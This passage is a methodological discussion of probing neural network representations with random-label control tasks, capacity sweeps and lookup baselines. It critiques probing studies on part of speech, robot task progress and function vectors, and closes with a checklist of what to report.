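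Reducing the probe from 300 to 10 hidden units lowers control accuracy by 31.3 points but part-of-speech accuracy by only 0.6. If the probe had to memorise each word's part of speech separately, both accuracies would have fallen by about the same amount. A probe that memorises much less can therefore still predict part of speech, as in Hewitt and Liang's experiment with 10 hidden units. The small probe can still memorise, since its control accuracy is 55% of the way from the floor to the ceiling. It may also rely on features that correlate with part of speech, such as word endings, and a control task with random labels cannot rule this out.

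Both accuracies fall together as the probe shrinks, and word-origin accuracy stays 2 to 5 points above control accuracy at every size. The probe needed the capacity to score high at 1,000 units, but the sweep can't show how the probe used it. The probe may have memorized the origin of each word, or the layer may encode spelling and the probe may have combined many clues, such as "ph" for Greek and "sk" for Norse.

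Reading a property can require a larger probe even when the probe memorises nothing. Suppose a property is present when two features of the layer, a and b, have the same value. No linear probe can test for this, but a probe with two hidden units can, because ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) is zero only if a equals b. A property that depends on many such comparisons needs many hidden units. Hewitt and Liang found that MLPs were still their most accurate probes for dependency edges after tuning for selectivity, and they suggest that a bilinear probe cannot access some of ELMo's information about sentence structure.

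Real accuracy can also fall before control accuracy does, for example if a weight penalty suppresses the weak directions that encode the property. That way of reducing capacity is then unsuitable for the test, and the researcher should try another.

Below 10 hidden units, part-of-speech accuracy falls sharply too, so the grid was wide enough. A sensible rule is to take the smallest probe whose real validation accuracy is within one point of the best. Here, that probe has 10 units. Choosing the probe with the highest selectivity would be a mistake, because although selectivity is 41.4 points at 3 units and 35.1 at 10, the 3-unit probe gets more than a fifth of the real part-of-speech labels wrong.

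### Task progress in a robot model

Two studies from 2026 applied random-label controls to MLP probes, and one did so in a capacity sweep. In both studies, memorising could not have raised a probe's control score.

In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) probed π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Their data was 500 simulated demonstrations of each of ten tasks, such as putting a named fruit on a plate. The probe had to predict what fraction of the demonstration remained, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. A linear probe on the first layer of the model's language component reached an R² of 0.95.

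They trained probes with 0 (a linear probe), 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 hidden units. At each width, they trained one probe on the real labels and another on labels they had permuted across all the vectors. They put each demonstration entirely in either the training set or the held-out set, and measured the mean absolute error on the held-out demonstrations. The gap between the real and control probes was large even at high capacities, which they interpret as evidence that the decodability of progress is a meaningful property of the layer.

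The permuted labels were shuffled per example, so they could not have tested this. Progress is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so always guessing 0.5 gives an average error of about 0.25, and no probe of any width could be expected to do better on the permuted labels. The linear probe's R² of 0.95 on the real labels corresponds to an average error of at most 0.065, so its gap was bound to be about 0.19 or more. A wide probe that had memorised every training label would have shown a similar gap.

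The sweep also stops before reaching a probe too weak for the real task. Even the linear probe, the smallest in the sweep, predicts progress well. Bhardwaj and colleagues could have reduced capacity further by penalizing the linear probe's 2,049 parameters or giving it fewer inputs. They also used a single seed, so there is no estimate of how much the results vary across seeds.

A control can detect memorisation only if something recurs across demonstrations. Scenes seem to recur, because the robot had memorised them. When the researchers changed the fruit named in the instruction, the robot still reached for the original fruit in all 10 episodes. One could divide every demonstration into ten stages and give each of the 100 combinations of task and stage one random progress value. A probe that recognised the sixth stage of the fruit task could then reuse the value it had learned for that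 stage.

Another experiment is more informative about memorisation. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained probes on some of the ten tasks and tested them on the rest, for every combination. With one training task, the average R² on unseen tasks was about 0.05. It rose to about 0.37 with three tasks and then levelled off, although the best combinations reached about 0.85. Much of the original 0.95 therefore depended on training and testing the probe on the same tasks. The probe may have memorised what each stage of a task looks like, or progress may be encoded somewhat differently in each task.

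### Function vectors and a selectivity threshold

Nadaf studied function vectors, which make a language model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, when added to its activations. In 10 of 72 combinations of model and task, the vector worked even though the model's own output layer could not decode the answer from any intermediate layer. Nadaf trained MLP probes to test whether the answer was present in a form that only a nonlinear classifier could decode.

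Nadaf trained a real and a control probe for each of 1,272 combinations of model, task and layer. Each probe had 1,024 hidden units and one output for every entry in the model's vocabulary. Each input word appeared in eight sentence templates and kept the same random control label in all eight. An answer counted as decodable if it was in the real probe's top ten predictions at least 10% of the time and selectivity was at least 0.05. Five of the ten cases met both criteria. The table shows some of the results, including tasks outside those ten cases.

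| Task | Model | Real | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of an object | All six | 0.82–0.88 | 0.88–0.99 |
| First letter of a word | Gemma-2 9B, instruction-tuned | 0.912 | 0.346 |
| First letter of a word | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.493 | 0.309 |
| Capital of a country | Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.396 | 0.125 |
| Category of a thing | Gemma-2 9B, base | 0.934 | 0.199 |

Nadaf split the data by word, so memorising a word's random label didn't help on the test set. Keeping that label fixed across templates could have revealed memorisation if the same words had appeared in both training and testing. Nadaf was right to reject the results for colours, but the control there showed that it was easy to guess among about eight colours, not that the probe had memorised labels.

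Splitting the data by word prevents memorisation from raising a probe's test accuracy. Of the 591 probes that were at least 95% accurate on their training data, 426 had memorised the training labels and scored below 10% on new words. The score of 0.912 for first letters therefore cannot come from stored answers for individual words. To measure how much these probes could memorise, Nadaf could have split the data by template instead, so that each word and its random label occurred in both the training and test data.

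The control is also an unreliable measure of guessing. With 26 letters, a fixed list of the ten most common first letters must be right for at least 38% of the words in the dataset, and probably for well over half. Both control scores for first letters in the table are below 38%, perhaps because the probes overfitted. The instruction-tuned Llama model's 0.493 counted as a success, but a fixed list might have scored as high. Calculating the score of the best fixed list for each task would show whether the probes did better.

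The test sets are small too. The colour task has 85 words, so about 17 were in the test set, and a single word changes the score by about 0.06, which is more than the selectivity threshold of 0.05. Nadaf used only one draw of control labels and one probe size, although the probing experiment took 58 minutes on one GPU. Repeating it with five draws would have taken less than five hours.

### Lookup or a complex encoding

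When both curves fall together, three further tests can help to tell lookup from a complex encoding.

The researcher trains the large probe on some word types and tests it on held-out ones. In the invented example, a word-origin accuracy near the 20% floor on the held-out words would suggest that the probe had memorized the origins of its training words. An accuracy of 70% would mean it had learned a pattern, perhaps in spelling, that extends to new words. Related words should be on the same side of the split. A low score is less conclusive than a high one, because the probe may have had too few word types to learn a complicated pattern.

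The lookup table from the first step of the procedure can also serve as a baseline on the real labels. It gives each word its most common training label, or the most common label overall if the word is new. Pimentel and colleagues did this for five languages. For parts of speech, lookup was right for 72% of words in Marathi and for 83% to 87% in the other four. For relation labels, which belong to pairs of words, their table looks up the pair first, then the dependent word, then its head, and finally falls back on the most common label. Its accuracy ranged from 58% in Turkish to 68% in English.

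In the invented example, each word has only one origin, so the lookup table scores 96% and lookup could explain all of the probe's 95.1% accuracy. For parts of speech, suppose the table scores 90%. The probe with 1,000 hidden units scores 97.2%, so it must be using more than the word's identity.

**Words whose label depends on context.** The table fails on 10% of tokens and that probe on 2.8%. Even if all of the probe's errors were on tokens where the table fails, it would still get at least 72% of those tokens right (7.2 of every 10).

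Measuring this directly is better, using words that occur with at least two labels in training. A researcher should report accuracy separately for tokens that have the word's usual label and for those that don't. A lookup table gets all of the first group right and all of the second wrong. Reporting accuracy only on the second group would reward a probe that avoids the usual label.

Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear and ten MLP probes and compared their errors. The largest share of the MLPs' improvement came from telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", where the linear probes tagged "rental" as a noun. Since "rental" can be either, storing one tag per word would not explain the improvement.

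High accuracy on such words could still come from memorised combinations of neighbouring words. Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing has the same limitation, because it subtracts only what the word itself predicts. A held-out test can also cover combinations if no pair of neighbouring words appears in both the training and test sets. For properties like word origin, which don't depend on context, only held-out word types can help.

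### What to report

A reader needs the following information to judge a probing result:

- the network, the layer, and how the researcher obtained one vector for words that the model splits into pieces;
- the labels and their frequencies, and the number of training and test examples and of distinct words in each set;
- how the data were split, and the share of test tokens whose word also occurs in training;
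- the probe's architecture and number of parameters, its weight penalty and dropout, the optimiser and learning rate schedule, and the number of steps at the checkpoint used;
- the unit that received each random label, how the labels were drawn, and the number of draws and seeds;
- real and control accuracy with their spread, and the floor and ceiling of each;
- both curves from the sweep, including the values at which real accuracy broke down, and the rule for choosing the final setting;
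- the lookup baseline, and accuracy on held-out word types or on words with several labels if both curves fell together.

A report of the main result for the invented part-of-speech probe could read: "We chose the smallest MLP whose validation accuracy was within one point of the best. It had 10 hidden units. Its test accuracy was 96.5 ± 0.2% on parts of speech (floor 20%, lookup baseline 90%) and 61.2 ± 1.1% on random labels for the same words (floor 20%, ceiling 96%), over three seeds and five label draws. With 1,000 hidden units, the accuracies were 97.1% and 92.9%."
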